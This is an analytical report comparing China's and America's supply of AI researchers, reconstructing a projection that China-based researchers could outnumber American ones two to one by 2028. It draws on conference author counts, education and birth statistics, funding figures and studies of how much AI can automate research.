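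Incentives to publish explain less of the rise. The Chinese-educated share of the most elite authors, those with oral presentations, rose from a tenth in 2019 to 26% in 2022, close to America's 28%. That share rose faster than the share among all authors. If Chinese researchers had merely become keener to submit papers, the increase should have been smallest among the papers that are hardest to place. China also leads on measures that don't depend on NeurIPS. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that China had 20.6% of citations to AI publications in 2024, compared with America's 12.6%, though Chinese researchers' habit of citing each other inflates China's figure.

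The best supported explanation is the growth in jobs and doctoral places in China, together with American restrictions that had a similar effect. Nobody has good enough data to measure precisely how much each cause contributed. The causes also reinforce each other, since a company that opens a laboratory in Beijing gives students a reason to take a doctorate there.

### The best case for a broad base

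The comparison with India can also support The Economist's argument. China could fill new laboratories quickly because it already had many mathematically trained graduates. If a country with few engineers had created as many doctoral places, its universities would have had to accept weaker candidates or leave places empty. On this view, the STEM base made a fast rise possible but did not cause it.

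Brookings also argues that scale matters, but acknowledges a drawback. Official youth unemployment in Chinese cities passed 20% in 2023, before statisticians changed how they measured it, and analysts blamed part of it on a mismatch between graduates' skills and the jobs available. A surplus of engineers is hard on the graduates but lets start-ups hire capable people cheaply.

The case for counting graduates with technical diplomas is strongest for the spread of technology, which was Daniel Hook's main interest. A factory that installs machine vision needs people who can connect cameras, clean data and repair robots, and a diploma in electronics may be enough for that. China installed more than 295,000 industrial robots in the latest yearly count, compared with 34,200 in the United States. China's output in technology-intensive manufacturing doubled between 2012 and 2024, to $2.4 trillion,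 according to the National Science Board.

A large manufacturing industry also leads to more robots, so the supply of engineers is not the only cause. In technology-intensive services, which include software, the United States accounts for 43% of world output and China for 11%. If a broad STEM base were the main thing that spreads AI through an economy, China should be doing better in software.

### Whether more researchers mean better models

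American laboratories still released the strongest models in late 2026, so China's lead in researchers has not given it a lead in models. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in September that a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, tends to follow close behind each major American release.

The gap between the best American and Chinese AI models has become much smaller. In May 2023 the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points on Arena, a ranking in which users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. By March 2026 the lead was 39 points, Rogelberg reported. Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, the 2.7% lead often given in news stories means little. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users prefer the stronger model's answer about 85% of the time when it leads by 300 points, and about 56% of the time when it leads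 by 39. Arena mostly tests short conversations, so the gap may be larger on long technical tasks.

The gap between Chinese and American models shrank in the same years that China overtook America in NeurIPS authors, but that does not show that having more authors caused it. Building one leading model takes a few hundred people, and China had more than enough researchers for that in 2019. A larger pool probably matters more for how many companies can compete. Stanford's AI Index counted 30 top models from China and 50 from the United States.

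America's position is also less strange than the author counts suggest. According to the same index, the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "by far", a broader group than people who publish at one conference. In studies of top papers, Chinese-origin authors contributed at least as much to American AI output as American-origin authors did (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so Chinese universities have improved American models as well as Chinese ones.

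The United States and China differ most in funding. In 2025, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. American firms received 60% of the world's venture capital in 2024 and Chinese firms 12%. The investment figures probably understate Chinese spending, because much of it comes from the state and large companies' own budgets. Even so, the funding gap is far wider than any difference in researchers.

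Much of that money buys advanced chips, which American export controls make hard for Chinese companies to get. 虎嗅网 lists original research as another American advantage, and says China's strengths are its many engineers and its speed in turning research into products. If researchers were the scarcest input, China should be ahead by now, so a lack of computing power is probably holding it back. Electricity is unlikely to be the obstacle. China's power system has never had less than 80% spare capacity, an energy analyst told Fortune, while America's ageing grid may limit new data centres. If Chinese companies could get enough good chips, their larger supply of researchers would probably help them more than it does now.

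## Projecting the supply of researchers to 2030

China's lead over the United States in resident AI researchers was only five to seven percentage points in 2025, but The Economist projected that by 2028 top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one. Nearly everyone who could be among those researchers in 2028 is already at university or in a laboratory, so it is possible to check much of the projection now.

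### Rebuilding the two-to-one figure

Two published counts are enough to reproduce the projection. MacroPolo placed 28% of NeurIPS authors in China and 42% in the United States in 2022, and The Economist's sample for 2025 had 37% and 32%. China gained nine points in three years and America lost ten. If both repeat that change by 2028:

China: 37% + 9 = 46%

United States: 32% − 10 = 22%

46 ÷ 22 ≈ 2.1

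Extending the ratio instead of the shares gives almost the same answer. The ratio rose 73%, from 0.67 to 1.16, and another 73% rise would bring it to 2.0. The Economist could have used either method.

The change is steeper in the Carnegie Endowment's figures, which The Information gives to one decimal place. China gained 13.5 points and America lost 12.2. The table shows the number of researchers in China for each one in America under four assumptions. The columns marked "Economist" start from MacroPolo's original shares for 2022.

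| Assumption after 2025 | 2028, Economist | 2028, Carnegie | 2030, Economist | 2030, Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each share changes by as many points a year as before | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| The ratio grows by the same percentage as before | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| The change in each share halves every three years | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Nothing changes | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

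A straight-line projection assumes that America will keep losing percentage points at the same rate, which cannot last long because its share would reach zero before 2035. A slowing trend assumes that China has already made its easiest gains. The data give this some support, since China gained 17 points and America lost 17 between 2019 and 2022, nearly twice the change over the next three years. However, the slowdown almost disappears if the Carnegie Endowment's figures for 2022 are used.

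The 2022 sample is also too small for a precise projection. If China's true share that year was 31% and America's 39%, well within the margin of error, the straight line reaches 1.7 by 2028. If the shares were 25% and 45%, it reaches 2.6.

The conference's growth is a better guide than extrapolating each country's percentage share. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo, and 5,823 in 2025. Multiplying those totals by the Carnegie Endowment's shares shows that China's output rose from the equivalent of 724 papers to 2,364, and America's from 1,239 to 1,991. China added about 2.2 papers for each one that America added. If the conference doubles again by 2028 and the two countries split their additional papers the same way, the ratio of Chinese to American papers will be about 1.6. For that ratio to reach 2, China would have to add almost four papers for each American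 one.

Researchers already established in America are unlikely to make up the difference by moving to China. If the total number of authors stayed fixed, about nine percentage points of America's 34% share would have to shift to China, which would require roughly 70% of the Chinese-educated authors working in America to move. In the Carnegie Endowment's follow-up study, only ten of 100 such people moved to China in six years.

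### The students who will publish by 2030

A 27-year-old who publishes research in 2030 will typically have taken the gaokao in 2021 and finished a bachelor's degree in 2025. Universities admitted 10.01 million students in 2021, including short-cycle students, according to Caixin's *Fewer Students Are Taking China's College Entrance Exam* (2026). Someone who started a bachelor's degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030 and is likely to publish between 2031 and 2036. The university places promised in the June 2026 education plan will therefore have almost no effect on the number of researchers publishing in 2030.

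Doctoral places affect the supply of researchers sooner, and where students do their doctorates is a good sign of where they will work. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) reports that 90% of the AI researchers in the 2022 sample who went to graduate school in China stayed there to work, and that 80% of those who went to graduate school in America stayed in America. Some of these researchers were still students, which inflates both rates. Even so, a doctoral place in China probably adds a researcher to the country's total for years.

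According to the education ministry's annual bulletins, China admitted about 105,200 new doctoral students in 2019 and 153,300 in 2023, an increase of 46%. At that pace, intake grows by about a third every three years. If the number of authors in China grew equally fast and the American number stayed the same, the ratio between them would rise from 1.2 to about 1.6 by 2028.

This matches the estimate from conference papers, though the agreement is partly luck. The ministry's figures cover every subject, and places in AI have probably grown faster than average, but some of the new places are for engineers who may never publish. A ratio of about 1.6 is still a more reasonable central estimate for 2028 than 2, and by 2030 the ratio could well be close to 2.

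### Births and exam candidates

China's falling birth rate will eventually reduce its supply of researchers, but hardly at all by 2030. Births fell from 14.7 million in 2019 to 7.9 million in 2025, according to the Bank of Finland bulletin *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (BOFIT, 2026). Caixin's *China’s Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026) reported that births fell by 1.62 million in 2025 alone.

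The decline has already reached primary schools. In 2025, 18.61 million children finished primary education and 14.62 million started it, according to the *2025年全国教育事业发展统计公报*. Chinese children usually start school at six, so the new pupils are mostly from the 14.7 million born in 2019, who will reach university age in about 2037. Births in 2025 were 46% lower than in 2019. The children born that year will reach university age in about 2043, and any who become AI researchers would begin publishing around 2050.

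China's university-age population will keep growing until the early 2030s. NewsDay's *China's demographic alarms blare as births hit historic low and population shrinks* reports that births peaked in 2016, at about 10 million more than in 2025. Children born in 2016 turn 18 in 2034. Official commentary puts the peak in the university-age population slightly earlier, in 2032, perhaps because several year groups born before 2016 were also large. Huang reports that kindergartens and primary schools are closing while university dormitories are still packed.

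The number of gaokao candidates fell by 450,000 in 2026, to 12.9 million, the second annual fall in a row. RTHK's *Chinese uni entrance exam numbers down by 450,000* (2026) attributes this to more teenagers choosing not to pursue academic degrees. The fall in births cannot be the reason, since the 2026 candidates were born in about 2008. The number of people finishing senior secondary school rose by 10.7% in 2025, to 14.46 million, so there was no shortage of possible candidates.

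The drop should have little effect on research. Caixin reported that in 2024 only 36.5% of candidates won a place on a standard bachelor's course, while almost 80% entered some form of higher education. With so much competition for bachelor's places, a 3% fall in candidates makes admission slightly easier and leaves few places empty.

### Jobs and subject choice in China

About 12.7 million Chinese graduates were due to enter the job market in 2026, according to Xinhua. That is about 4% more than the 12.22 million projected for 2025, a figure that probably includes people with master's degrees and doctorates. Caixin's figure of 11.05 million for 2025 would make the increase 15%, but it appears to leave those graduates out.

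Many of these graduates will struggle to find suitable work. The official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 who were not studying reached 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since China adopted its current measure in 2023. A few AI researchers, meanwhile, can earn very high salaries. Chinese media reported in late 2024 that Xiaomi, a maker of phones and cars, had offered the DeepSeek researcher Luo Fuli a salary of about 10 million yuan. The typical computing graduate is not competing for jobs like Luo's. Routine programming is one of AI's strengths, so job prospects for ordinary programmers could worsen even as those for researchers improve.

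Poor job prospects would normally lead students to choose other subjects. In China, however, the number of places would stay the same, so computing courses would still fill, but with weaker students. The effect on research would then appear in the quality of doctoral applicants well before it appeared in the number of STEM students.

Recent figures do not show that unemployment is persuading graduates to stay at university. Applications for the national postgraduate entrance examination fell from a record 4.74 million for 2023 entry to 3.43 million for 2026. There are still more than two applicants for every place, so the fall has not reduced the number of postgraduates.

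### Computing and doctoral funding in America

American students can respond quickly to the job market, and many have. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62% of the university departments that replied had fewer computing undergraduates than a year earlier. American computing degrees had more than doubled over the preceding decade, so the students who will be publishing in 2028 come from large classes. The students now avoiding computing would have published mostly after 2030.

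Cuts to doctoral funding affect the supply of researchers sooner. The National Science Foundation awarded 1,500 graduate research fellowships in 2025, down from just over 2,000 the year before.

The 11% fall in new doctoral students at leading American universities would change the 2028 count very little, even if it lasts. If a doctorate takes five years and intake stays that low from 2026, three of the five year groups would be smaller by 2028, and there would be about 7% fewer doctoral students in total. Students make up about 30% of Western AI researchers, so America would lose around 2% of its AI researchers. The loss would grow after 2030, when the smaller classes finish and there are fewer new PhDs to hire.

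### AI that does the research

Having twice as many researchers is twice as valuable only if people remain the scarce input, which is less certain now that AI does part of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it warrants some caution.

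An outside assessment supports this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check much of the reasoning.

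Models have done much worse when they had to come up with the ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar limit in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

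These findings are compatible because much laboratory work is engineering with a clear test of success, whereas choosing a worthwhile question and noticing a wrong result are harder to automate. Li Hongyang, who supervises doctoral students at the University of Hong Kong, told Xinhua that grades often miss a key quality, the ability to spot flaws in existing research. Duan Nan, a vice-president of the e-commerce company JD, thinks people will still have to steer AI and judge what it produces. Both have a stake in the value of human expertise, but the experiments so far support their views.

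If AI takes over more of the engineering, China's large number of student researchers will probably be less of an advantage, since students do much of that work. People with excellent judgment will matter more, because each can direct many AI agents. Having a larger share of students study STEM adds few such people if most of them would have studied science anyway.

Running many agents also takes a lot of computing power, and American companies have more of it. If better models and more chips let each American researcher do twice as much as a Chinese one, a two-to-one lead in people would give China no lead in research. But Chinese researchers use AI too, and if it raises productivity equally in both countries, China's advantage in numbers will matter as much as before.

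### Signs that the projection is failing

The next counts of NeurIPS authors will be the most direct test. If the ratio is below 1.5 in 2027, it would have to rise by more than a third in one year to reach two to one on time. China's retention rate also has to keep rising. If it stays at 69% and other patterns of movement do not change, the ratio would reach two to one only if about 80% of all NeurIPS authors had a Chinese first degree, up from 57% in 2025.

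| Indicator | Latest value | Value that would count against the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in China for each author in America | 1.2 in 2025 | Below 1.5 in 2027 |
| America's share of authors | 32% to 34% in 2025 | 30% or more in 2027 |
| China's retention rate | 69% in 2025 | 69% or lower in 2027 |
| New doctoral students in China | 153,300 in 2023 | No growth for two years in a row |
| New doctoral students at leading American universities | Down 11% | Back to the earlier level by autumn 2027 |
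| Share of a human method's gain that AI achieves without having seen the method | 15% in Epoch AI's test | Close to 100%, repeatedly |

The two rows on doctoral students matter more for 2030 than for 2028. The last row is for checking whether the number of researchers still matters. If AI could reliably invent such methods, China could reach a two-to-one lead in researchers and gain little from it.
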